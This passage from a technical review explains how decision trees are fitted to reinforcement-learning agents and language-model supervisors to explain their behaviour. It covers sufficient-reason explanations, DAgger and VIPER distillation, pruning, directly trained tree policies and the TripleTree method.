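Some users might accept a shorter reason that holds only with high probability, such as 95%. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that such reasons are harder to find, since no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a minimal one unless P = NP. Dropping features one at a time no longer works, because adding a true condition can make the prediction less likely. In the earlier table of eight combinations of distance, speed and road surface, the vehicle brakes in five, but in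 only one of the four at 30 metres. If all eight are equally likely, adding the condition that the distance is 30 metres lowers the probability of braking from 62.5% to 25%. The problem becomes tractable again if each part of the tree shares only a few features with the rest.

### Does redundancy make the path a bad explanation?

A redundant path is still a correct sufficient reason, but it can mislead readers into thinking that every condition mattered. For example, an engineer investigating unwanted braking at leaf 4 might spend time checking the distance sensor, even though no reading from it could have changed the action.

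The full path is more useful than the minimal reason for someone who wants to edit the tree. If the engineer changes leaf 4 to coasting, fast vehicles on wet roads will coast when the obstacle is at least 20 metres away, but will still brake when it is nearer. The minimal reason leaves out the distance, so it does not show which cases the edit affects. The best explanation to display therefore depends on whether the reader wants to know what guaranteed the action or which part of the tree produced it.

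Izza and colleagues also conclude that the informal belief that trees are interpretable is justified, because programs can compute rigorous explanations efficiently. This supports using trees with a small program that removes redundant conditions, a much milder position than calling their interpretability a myth.

McTavish and colleagues, a group that includes Rudin, responded in 2025 by accepting that paths can be redundant and simplifying the whole tree in advance. In their simplified form, any group of conditions that applies to a case is a non-redundant explanation. If the simplification takes into account that a speed of at least 15 is also at least 5, the vehicle's braking rule becomes:

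*Brake if (the distance is under 20 and the speed is at least 5) or (the speed is at least 15 and the road is wet).*

The two groups now overlap, but they cannot conflict, because both guarantee braking. When the vehicle brakes near an obstacle on a wet road, a reader also sees both reasons, whereas the path to leaf 1 gives only one. The shortest form can still omit some minimal reasons, so McTavish and colleagues offer a longer version, the Blake canonical form, that lists them all.

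Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, criticize the simplification method, showing that it can need exponential time and memory and that the number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. They prove that polynomial-time algorithms can find non-redundant explanations, handle missing values and test whether two trees are equivalent, all without simplifying the whole tree. On trees chosen to trigger the worst case, their algorithms were orders of magnitude faster than the simplification method.

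McTavish and colleagues had already argued that their method is efficient for trees with few leaves, so the disagreement is mostly about large trees. The simplified rules are worth having for a small tree because they shorten the description of the whole policy as well as individual explanations, but shortening each path as needed is safer for a large tree. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) is more flexible because it uses a form of logic programming to generate several types of explanation, including sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, from the same encoding of a tree.

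## How is a tree fitted to an agent, and how large must it be?

The simplest way to fit a tree to an agent, called behaviour cloning, is to record the states the agent meets and the actions it takes, then run CART on the record. The observer in the first section did this with ten records of the example vehicle and got a three-leaf tree. This can work well for predicting what the agent will do in familiar situations, but it is risky if the tree has to drive the vehicle itself. One mistake can take the vehicle into states the agent never met, for which the tree has no training data.

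*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much an imitator's mistakes can add to its total loss on a task. Suppose the task lasts *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the tree disagrees with the agent in a fraction ε of the states the agent visits. The tree's total loss can then exceed the agent's by up to *T*²ε, because the tree has *T* chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. Over 100 steps, an error rate of one in 1,000 could add 10 to the total loss, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step.

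### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the agent and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier records and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that does best on fresh trips.

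*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop, in which the expert corrects the learner's actions in the states the learner visits.

The three-leaf tree from the first section shows what the loop adds. The tree accelerates if the obstacle is at least 20 metres away and the speed is under 15 m/s, and brakes otherwise. Suppose the tree now drives on a dry road for the first time, starting 60 metres from an obstacle at 14 m/s, with the same physics as the earlier trips.

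| Second | State the tree reaches | Tree's action | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 m, 14 m/s | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| 1 | 44 m, 16 m/s | Brake | Coast |
| 2 | 36 m, 8 m/s | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| 3 | 26 m, 10 m/s | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| 4 | 14 m, 12 m/s | Brake | Brake |
| 5 | 10 m, 4 m/s | Brake | Coast |
| 6 | 10 m, stopped | Brake | Coast |

Adding these seven answers to the ten original records gives CART its first examples of coasting. The new tree again splits at 20 metres. Near the obstacle it now splits at 5 m/s, which matches the real policy and is halfway between the fastest coasting record (4 m/s) and the slowest braking one (6 m/s). Far from the obstacle it splits at 15 m/s and then has to separate one braking record from one coasting record. A test on the road, speed or distance would separate them, and CART needs more data to identify the right one.

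Cloning would have added the agent's own dry-road trip instead. On that trip the agent braked at 8 m/s and then stood still, so it was never moving slowly near the obstacle. CART would have put the lower speed threshold at 3 m/s, halfway between 0 and 6, and the cloned tree would then brake at 4 m/s, where the agent coasts.

DAgger's guarantee is that the extra cost grows in proportion to *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate on the states that the successive learners reach and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, the earlier numbers give 0.2 instead of 10. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. The proof also assumes a kind of error function that trees do not have, so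 it does not cover trees, although DAgger is still a sensible procedure for them.

Kohler and colleagues found that policies from DAgger collected more reward than policies from cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots. They treat cloning, DAgger and a third method, Q-DAgger, as settings of a single algorithm, with cloning stopping after one round. Their reward comparison pools trees with other kinds of policy, so it does not show how large the gap is for trees alone.

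### When the tree cannot practise

DAgger needs an agent that can be queried in any state and an environment where a partly trained tree can safely make mistakes. Someone with only a log of the agent's behavior has neither, so they can only use cloning. Someone who can run the agent but doesn't want the tree to act during training can still choose more useful states to record.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) added random noise to the actions of an agent that balances a pole on a cart. The noise pushed the agent towards failure, so the record showed how it recovered. They also gave the tree a hand-made feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that a single test could draw a slanted boundary. With this help, a tree of depth 7 kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.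 The agent's force varied smoothly, but the tree could only jump between fixed levels, so its force switched direction rapidly. On a real machine, this could cause wear, which the return doesn't measure.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) recorded an agent that reroutes electricity through a simulated grid with 14 substations. They kept only the states in which at least one line was above 85% of capacity. A grid is calm most of the time, so without this filter the tree would have used much of its limited size on states where the choice of action hardly matters.

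### Q-DAgger and VIPER

Q-DAgger measures how much a choice matters instead of relying on a hand-picked filter. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, start from the agent's action values. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy. Each state gets the weight

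$$w(s) = Q(s, a^*) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where *a*\* is the action the agent would choose, normally the one with the highest value. The weight is therefore the gap between the best action and the worst.

Suppose that on an open road accelerating is worth 10 and coasting 9.9. A tree that chooses wrongly there loses only 0.1, so the state's weight is 0.1. Just in front of an obstacle, braking is worth 10 and accelerating −90, so the weight is 100. Q-DAgger therefore counts a mistake in front of the obstacle 1,000 times as heavily as one on the open road, while plain DAgger counts them equally.

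VIPER, the version of Q-DAgger for trees, leaves CART unchanged and applies the weights by resampling. In each round, it draws records from the collected data with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits a tree to that sample. It is 1,000 times as likely to draw the state in front of the obstacle as the one on the open road, so CART uses its early splits to get high-weight states right.

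The weight can be too large, because it measures the loss from the worst possible mistake, which the tree may not make. If the vehicle's three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −90, the weight is 100 even when the tree only confuses the first two, which loses 0.1. Many agents have no action values. For those that output a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead. With two actions, a state's weight is then about 4.6 if the agent is 99% sure of one of them, and about 0.4 if it is 60% sure. This is a good substitute only if the agent is surer when more is at stake.

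The weighting made trees much smaller on Pong, an Atari game of table tennis. The agent was a neural network that won every point, for a score of 21. The trees received seven features, such as the ball's position and velocity. This table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
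| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Raising the VIPER tree's score from 20 to 21 points makes it six times as large, going from 127 nodes to 769. (A tree with *L* leaves has 2*L* − 1 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, so 769 nodes means 385 leaves.) Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check for safety, and 769 nodes is small for that purpose. A person who wants to read the policy might prefer the 127-node tree, even though it scores one point less.

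*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, are still not the best for their size.

### Return at a given size

The tree size needed depends mostly on the task. For a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move to the right, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that earned the maximum return with one test and two leaves. Their tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the neural network's 4,189.

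The widest comparison is by Kohler and colleagues, who distilled neural networks into about 40,000 policies from 15 classes: linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and small neural networks. About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control tasks, such as cart-pole, and these almost always matched the original agents. Policies for simulated robots and Atari games on average did not, although some fairly simple ones solved Pong and half-cheetah.

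No policy solved Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine and the state has 180 dimensions. The trees tested had at most 128 nodes and were fitted to at most 100,000 samples, so a larger tree or more data might still succeed. Kohler and colleagues measured simplicity by running time and file size, and found that no class of policy had the best trade-off between return and simplicity on every task. A tree had the best trade-off on Pong, and a small neural network did on lunar lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently. Trees tended to collect the most reward on Atari games, and small networks on classic control tasks.

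*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, by Ringer and Tokic, allows much larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves. Here are some of the returns:

| Task | Tree | Original agent |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees nearly match the agents on the first three tasks but collect only about half the return on the last two. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably the cause. The robots in those two tasks each have six joints, and each leaf has to fix the force on all six at once, so smooth movement needs many leaves.

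The share of an agent's return that a tree keeps can be a misleading measure of the tree, because it also depends on how good the agent was. The half-cheetah tree from 2018 kept 96% of its agent's return, while Ringer and Tokic's kept only 56%. But Ringer and Tokic's agent scored twice as much, so their tree still had the higher return, with about a fifth as many leaves.

Trees can also outperform the agents they imitate. Ringer and Tokic suggest that their lunar lander agent had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The power-grid tree had 100 leaves and chose the agent's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states, yet its mean reward was 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the agent. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the agent.

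One reason Dmitruka and Freivalds give is that the agent's training had not fully converged, so it chose partly at random between actions it rated about equally, while the tree always picks the same action in a given state. If so, the agent might have improved just as much by always taking its preferred action, without a tree. The policy was also unusually easy to compress. The agent could choose from 219 actions, but two dominated in stressed states, and a single leaf near the top of the tree covered 89.6% of the samples.

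In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) cloned agents that play Atari games from images. They used a neural network to reduce each image to 16 numbers, then fitted trees and linear models to those numbers. The trees generally did better than the linear models, although the trees' tests use numbers that have no predefined meaning.

### Pruning by use

CART often grows a larger tree than the task needs. Cart-pole needs only a handful of leaves, but Ringer and Tokic report that their trees grew well beyond that when their size was not limited. They therefore prune the trees afterwards, and their most successful method removes the parts the agent rarely uses.

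The program runs the tree on the task and counts how often each node is visited. It removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and measures the smaller tree's return. If the return is still acceptable, the program keeps the change, merges any neighbouring leaves that now give the same action, and counts the visits again. If the return has fallen too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half, until it has isolated the nodes that the tree needs.

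The lowest acceptable return after each step is

$$R_{\min} = \min\bigl(\max(R_{\text{prev}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}} - \Delta\bigr),$$

where *R*_base is the return of the unpruned tree, *R*_prev is the return after the last accepted step, Δ is the loss allowed per step, and Φ is a floor. Suppose the unpruned tree scores 500, a step may lose 10, and the floor is 450. The first pruned tree must score at least 490. If it scores 491, the next one needs only 481. Small losses can therefore add up, but never past 450.

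For cart-pole, the last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. For the version of lunar lander with continuous actions, the trade-off was much less smooth:

| Leaves | Return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116 and scored above 200, the threshold for solving the task. But removing one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points. When returns vary this much, the tree that scores best among many candidates is partly chosen by luck, so it should be tested again on new episodes.

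Visit counts also understate the importance of leaves used in emergencies. A leaf that makes the vehicle brake for a pedestrian might be used on one trip in 1,000, so it would be among the first candidates for removal. The return check is meant to prevent this, but if it covers 100 trips, there is about a 90% chance that none of them includes a pedestrian. The program would then measure no drop in return and delete the leaf. Q-DAgger would give the same state a high weight, provided it appeared in the data. When a tree is pruned for a dangerous task, the check should therefore include staged emergencies.

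### Training the tree as the policy

Every method described so far depends on a small tree being able to imitate the agent. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when a tree approximates the agent poorly, the resulting policy also performs poorly. The alternative is to train the tree directly by reinforcement learning. The usual training methods make many tiny changes to a neural network, each in the direction that improves the return. A tree can't be adjusted this way, because moving a threshold slightly either changes none of the recorded decisions or flips some of them completely.

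Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by growing a new tree in every round. Their method, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. Each round, it runs the current policy for 10,000 steps and uses a neural network, needed only during training, to estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. It then raises the target probabilities of the better actions, lowers those of the worse ones, and fits a new regression tree to these targets with the standard greedy method. If the new tree improves the training objective, it replaces the old one. After 1,500 rounds, DTPO returns the best tree it has found, with each leaf fixed to its most probable action.

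Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER imitated a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values. These are average returns:

| Task | DTPO tree | VIPER tree | DQN that VIPER imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 494 | 367 | 306 |
| Tiger against antelope | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
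| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 grid | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Pendulum | −628 | −207 | −154 |

On the first two tasks, VIPER imitated a poor agent and produced a poor tree. In noughts and crosses, the DQN almost always won, but no tree with 16 leaves could copy all of its play, and imitating it gave a worse small tree than training one directly. Imitation was clearly better on the last two tasks. Overall, VIPER did well when Q-learning found a good agent, and DTPO was useful when it didn't, though each average comes from only three training runs.

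Vos and Verwer also varied the number of leaves. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal performance on cart-pole, eight on a 4 × 4 frozen lake and 16 on the pendulum. A harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down, needed at least 64. The four-leaf tree for the standard cart-pole tests which way the pole is turning and which way it leans, and in effect moves the cart towards the side the pole leans to.

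Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, adjust an existing tree instead of growing a new one. Their method, SYMPOL, stores a score for every feature at every node, and each node tests the feature with the highest score. When the tree acts, each node applies an ordinary yes-or-no test to one feature. During training, SYMPOL treats these hard choices as if they were smooth so that it can compute how to change the scores and thresholds. A change near the top of the tree can redirect most of the states below it, so SYMPOL collects more and more experience between updates to keep training stable.

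Training a tree directly avoids the drop in performance from converting a trained policy into one. On the pendulum task, Marton and colleagues' neural network scored −191, while distilled trees of depth 5 and 8 scored −1,251 and −854. SYMPOL's directly trained tree scored −323. Across the tasks, SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 60 for the distilled trees of depth 5 and 292 for those of depth 8. An earlier approach trains a "soft" tree, which sends each state down both branches in different proportions, then converts it into a tree that sends each state down only one. The converted tree scored −1,343 on the pendulum, worse than either distilled tree.

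Soft trees can still convert well on some problems. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes a soft tree for bridge maintenance that was pruned to a single test and two leaves. That test is oblique, though, meaning it combines several measurements of the bridge's condition.

SYMPOL's small trees did not perform well on every task. On lunar lander, SYMPOL scored −57, better than the distilled trees (−197 and −150) but far below the network's 241. Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree scored 206 on the continuous version of the task, so a good small policy may exist that SYMPOL failed to find. Vos and Verwer likewise warn that DTPO can get stuck on a policy that no small change improves.

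Because a directly trained tree is the policy, any fault a reader finds in it is also a fault in the agent. Marton and colleagues give an example from a grid world where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the same corner. SYMPOL solved the task, but the tree's tests showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, not to look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had predicted from the tree. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree solved the varied version.

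However, this approach cannot explain an existing agent. A hospital or carmaker that wants to know why its current neural network acts as it does still needs a tree fitted to that network.

### Trees fitted to language models

Recent work applies the same idea to agents controlled by large language models, which are slow and expensive to run at every step. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, to supervise a simulated warehouse robot. The robot's ordinary controller can freeze when something unexpected blocks its route. The supervisor reads a status report every two seconds and chooses from a short list of responses, such as planning a new route, waiting, or calling a human.

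One method grows the tree while the robot works. Each report goes to the tree first, and then to the language model only if no trusted rule covers it. The model's answer becomes a new rule, which counts as trusted once the model has confirmed it in a second episode. If the model later gives a different answer to a report that the rule covers, the program splits the rule at the first feature on which that report differs from the one that produced the rule. As in DAgger, the tree's own actions determine which states the teacher, here the language model, has to label.

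After each episode, the program also checks whether the teacher model was right by replaying the simulation with one response removed and comparing the outcomes. The model had taught the tree to wait whenever a pedestrian was ahead. The replays showed that waiting was mostly unnecessary or harmful, though it had looked successful because the pedestrian usually walked on. In all three training runs, the program dropped the rule at the sixth episode.

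After 200 training layouts, Ceder and colleagues froze the trees and tested them on 20 new layouts in which the controller alone always failed. Without consulting the language model, the trees handled an average of 18.3 layouts correctly, compared with 16.3 for the model alone and 18 for a set of hand-written rules. Trees trained without the replays also handled 18, so most of the advantage over the model on these layouts does not come from the replays. Some of it may come from speed. The tree answers in about six millionths of a second, while the model takes about 1.5 seconds, by which time the robot's situation may have changed.

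The task suited a tree because the designers supplied the features, their thresholds and the order in which the tree could test them, and the finished trees had only about 30 rules. The language model sometimes taught a retired rule again, even though its prompt included the record of why the rule had failed.

Other systems also replace the agent with a stand-in that takes less compute to run, but they obtain it differently. *TabAgent* (2026) trains small classifiers to replace a language model's choices from a fixed list, such as which tools to consider for a task. It is a form of behaviour cloning because it needs only the logs of successful runs, which may contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the language model writes the tree itself. One tree predicts what a human or AI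 partner will do, a second uses this prediction to choose the agent's action, and the model then turns both into program code. *Program Distillation* (2026) has a language model write and repeatedly improve whole programs, which on average outperformed a standard reinforcement learning method across 27 control tasks. Programs can use loops and memory as well as branches, so they can express policies that no small tree can, but their decisions are not guaranteed to follow a single short path of tests.

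## What can a tree show beyond the agent's next action?

Leaf 2 of the example vehicle's tree covers every state within 20 metres of an obstacle at less than 5 m/s, and the vehicle coasts in all of them. If it has stopped 4 metres away, it stays there safely. If it is 10 metres away and moving at 4 m/s, it hits the obstacle three seconds later. Separating these two states would not improve predictions of the vehicle's action, so a tree fitted only to actions keeps them together and does not show that the second leads to a collision.

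Bewley and Lawry's TripleTree method grows a single tree that predicts the agent's future reward and how the state is about to change, as well as the agent's next action. It also estimates how the agent moves from leaf to leaf.

### One tree for three targets

TripleTree first uses the order of the log to give each record a value, which is the total reward that followed it, with later rewards discounted:

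$$V_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k R_{t+k}.$$

*R* is the reward at each step, *T* is the time left in the episode, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1 and the reward is, as before, one point per metre and −100 for a collision, the stopped vehicle has a value of 0. The moving vehicle covers 10 more metres and then crashes, so its value is −90. These values are the rewards the vehicles went on to collect, which may differ from what the agent predicted.

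The third target is the change in each feature between one record and the next. For the moving vehicle, the distance falls by 4 metres per second and the speed stays the same. For the stopped vehicle, no feature changes.

To choose a split, TripleTree works out how much each candidate reduces the impurity of each target. For numerical targets, such as value, impurity means variance. It then combines the three reductions:

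$$Q^* = \theta_A\frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V\frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D\frac{Q_D}{I_D}.$$

The subscripts stand for action, value and change of state (the derivative). *Q* is the reduction in impurity, and *I* is the impurity of the whole log before any splits. Dividing by *I* puts the three targets on a common scale, and the weights θ set how much each one matters. The result is an ordinary policy tree if all the weight is on action. If all the weight is on value or on change of state, the tree models only that target.

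Suppose half the records in leaf 2 are of the stopped vehicle and half are of the moving one. All the records have the same action, so every split scores 0 for action, and CART would stop there. But splitting on whether the speed is under 2 m/s reduces the variance in value from 2,025 to 0. If the variance across the whole log is 4,050, the split scores 0.5 for value, so TripleTree may make it.

TripleTree also changes the order in which the tree grows, always splitting the leaf with the most remaining impurity, weighted by its number of records, until the tree reaches a limit on leaves. The order matters because the three targets must share a limited number of splits.

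Three separate trees of the same size would each predict its own target better, but a single tree makes all its predictions for the same regions. A reader can therefore learn that in one region the vehicle coasts, is getting closer to the obstacle and will probably crash.

### Regions as concepts

Bewley and Lawry take the idea of describing an agent by regions from Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. Gärdenfors treats observations as points in a space and proposes that the building blocks of abstract reasoning are convex regions whose observations are all similar in some important way. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. He calls these regions natural properties, and people combine them into concepts such as objects and events.

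Each leaf is a box, and boxes are always convex, so each leaf has the right shape to be a natural property. The full set of states in which the vehicle brakes is not convex. On a wet road, it brakes when it is 10 metres from an obstacle at 6 m/s and when it is 50 metres away at 16 m/s, but it accelerates at the midpoint, 30 metres and 11 m/s. The tree therefore describes braking with two regions, which a driver might call "close to an obstacle" and "too fast for a wet road".

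Convex regions do not have to be boxes, though. To a driver, "less than two seconds from the obstacle" is a single idea, but its edge is slanted when distance is plotted against speed, so no single box can match it. The theory also doesn't define what counts as similar; TripleTree's user decides that by setting the weights. The theory gives a reason to look for regions, but it doesn't guarantee that people will recognise the ones the tree finds.

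### How the agent moves between leaves

For each pair of leaves, TripleTree estimates the probability that a visit to the first leaf ends with a move to the second, and the average length of the visits that do. Suppose the log has four visits to leaf 5, where the vehicle coasts at high speed on a dry road. Three of them last 2, 2 and 5 seconds and end with a move to leaf 1, where the vehicle brakes near an obstacle. The fourth ends with a move to leaf 4 when it starts to rain. The probability of moving from leaf 5 to leaf 1 is then 0.75, and the average time before that move is 3 seconds. Counting visits rather than records gives the 5-second visit the same weight as the others.

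These numbers can be used to simulate the agent's trip from one leaf to another. A program first uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the most probable sequence of leaves connecting the two. It then draws a line through the leaves' boxes and adjusts it until its direction in each box matches the average change of state there as closely as possible. Bewley and Lawry report that the adjustment generally works well but is slow and can settle on a poor route.

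The simulated trip may never have occurred in the log, so it can help answer questions about routes nobody recorded, but it can also be a trip the agent could not make. The probabilities depend only on the current leaf, while the agent's next step may also depend on its history. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how grouping states can break the Markov property in this way.

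The example vehicle has this problem. If it enters leaf 1 from leaf 5, 12 metres from the obstacle at 16 m/s, it brakes twice and stops. If it enters from leaf 3, 14 metres away at 12 m/s, it brakes once, slows to 4 m/s, and coasts into the obstacle. Both trips go from leaf 1 to leaf 2. If they are equally common, a chain of leaves gives each a 50% chance of a collision, although the first always stops safely and the second always crashes. Splitting by value and change of state helps because it separates fast vehicles from slow ones, but no tree of limited size is sure to remove the problem.

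A search can also fail to find a route because the agent did not make that trip while the log was being recorded. This makes failed searches less reliable as information about which states the agent cannot reach, which is how Bewley and Lawry treat them.

### The road experiment

Bewley and Lawry first tested TripleTree on a simulated vehicle that drives along a straight road with a wall at each end. The state consists of the vehicle's position and speed, and the vehicle can only accelerate slightly left or right. Hitting a wall ends the episode. They created four versions of the task by varying the reward for hitting each wall and for moving fast, and computed the best policy for each on a grid of 900 states. They then recorded 10,000 samples of each policy and grew trees with up to 200 leaves.

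For each target, the most accurate tree was the one that put all the weight on that target. With equal weighting, the errors for action and change of state fell more slowly as the tree grew, but they ended at almost the same level. The gap was largest at around 50 to 100 leaves. For value, the gap was larger and did not close. In some parts of the road, the value varied a lot while the action and the movement stayed the same, so the best leaves to split differed between targets.

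Trees grown only to predict the change of state also predicted actions well. This is unsurprising, because the vehicle's action is its acceleration, which is the change in one of the two features. Predicting actions and predicting changes of state could conflict more on a task where actions affect the state less directly.

The best weights depend on what the tree is for. One way to avoid large errors on any target is to compare each error with that of a one-leaf tree, which always predicts the average, and choose the weights that minimise the largest of the three relative errors. Bewley and Lawry tried 21 sets of weights and chose 0.6 for value and 0.2 for each of the other two targets.

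With only two features, every leaf is a rectangle on a chart, and a program can colour it by any of the leaf's predictions. One chart showed an isolated patch of states in which the vehicle accelerated towards the right-hand wall. A crash was already unavoidable there, and the vehicle was collecting the reward for speed while it could. A chart of actions alone would make this look like a mistake. In the version with a penalty of 100 for hitting either wall, the vehicle moved back and forth around the middle of the road. The value of a state was high if the vehicle could keep doing this from there, and low otherwise.

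The method that finds the smallest change to an action also works for value. For one state on the road, it showed that the value would be 0.3 or less if the position were at least 2.64 and the speed at least 0.024.

### The lunar lander

The second test used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to land a spacecraft between two flags. The state has eight features: horizontal and vertical position and speed, tilt, rotation speed, and whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent controls a main engine and a side engine. Bewley and Lawry recorded 100,000 observations and grew a tree with up to 1,000 leaves, weighting the targets equally. They chose the 450-leaf version by checking the errors on separate data. The errors were still well above zero, especially for change of state.

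Boxes with eight dimensions do not fit on a chart, so they used two kinds of plot:

- **A projection** shows two features and averages over the other six. Each leaf counts in proportion to its number of records and to how much of its box lies behind that part of the chart. If a leaf has 100 records and a quarter of its box lies there, it counts as 25. This assumes that records are spread evenly within each box.
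- **A slice** fixes the other six features at chosen values and shows only the boxes that the slice cuts through. This suits counterfactuals that change one or two features, because the reader can also see what the agent would do in nearby states.

The task is symmetric, so a perfect agent would land equally well from the left and from the right. The projections showed that this agent collected more reward and took a straighter route when it came from the left. In simulated trajectories, its approaches from the right were wider, and some missed the landing zone, so the craft had to shuffle along the ground and lost reward. The craft returned smoothly to upright when tilted one way but tended to swing too far when tilted the other way. Bewley and Lawry call the policy "chronically asymmetric", even though it had the highest score of any agent in the collection they took it from.

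A policy tree could have shown that the agent steers differently on the two sides, but the value predictions were needed to show that the difference lowers reward, and the movement predictions to show how. However, the projections and the trajectories come from the same tree, so they are not independent evidence. A projection also averages over speed and tilt, which may have differed between the two sides. One could check the finding without a tree by comparing the returns of recorded landings from the left and from the right.

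These insights came from charts and query answers that a program produced from the tree, a compact summary of the log, rather than from reading the tree's 449 tests. People who use a tree this way still have to know what to ask. Eight features give 28 possible pairs to plot, and the researchers chose pairs that make sense to someone who knows how spacecraft move. They did not test whether other people could find the asymmetry or understand it from the plots. Their method for explaining why an action changed works only with two features, so it could not describe the landings in words. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, still listed thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work.

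### Trees that imitate the agent's own estimates

Some agents estimate the return for each action, and a tree can imitate those estimates directly. Liu, Schulte and colleagues did this for deep Q-networks in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018). They grow one tree per action, and each leaf contains a linear formula instead of a constant. When new data arrive, the program first adjusts the formulas, and it splits a leaf only if this does not help enough. The leaves can also store rewards and transition probabilities, as TripleTree's do.

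A tree that predicts action values covers actions the agent did not take, whereas TripleTree estimates the reward that followed the actions it did take. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. For a car that has almost stopped on the left slope, one tree's rule gives pushing right the highest of the three action values, −29.4. The gap between that value and the other two shows how strongly the network prefers pushing right. Building such a tree requires access to the network's estimates, while TripleTree needs only a log with rewards.

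Liu and colleagues also used the trees to play, always choosing the action with the highest estimate. The table gives the average returns for trees fitted to data from the network's training, with the number of leaves in brackets.

| Task | Network | Tree with linear leaves | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −126 | −155 (621) | −157 (1,772) |
| Cart-pole | 176 | 146 (658) | 101 (55,531) |
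| Flappy Bird | 123 | 98 (579) | 79 (700) |

On cart-pole, CART grew almost as many leaves as the 70,000 recorded transitions it was given, so it had mostly memorised them. The linear formulas allowed much smaller trees, but several hundred formulas are still too many to read. In Flappy Bird, where the input is an image, the trees also test single pixels.

Closer estimates did not always lead to better play. On mountain car, another method with linear leaves had an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the trees by Liu and colleagues, but its return was worse, at −179. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because that method fitted all of the training data equally, including the early period when the network still played badly. Playing well also depends on ranking the actions correctly. If braking is worth 10 and coasting 9.9, an error of 0.2 in one value can reverse the choice, while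 overestimating both by 5 does not change it.

### Smaller maps of behaviour

Later work kept the map of regions and transitions but made it small enough to read. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, used a tree to show how an agent's behaviour changes during training. Their tree ignores actions and rewards, and splits the state space wherever that best separates the different stages of training. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

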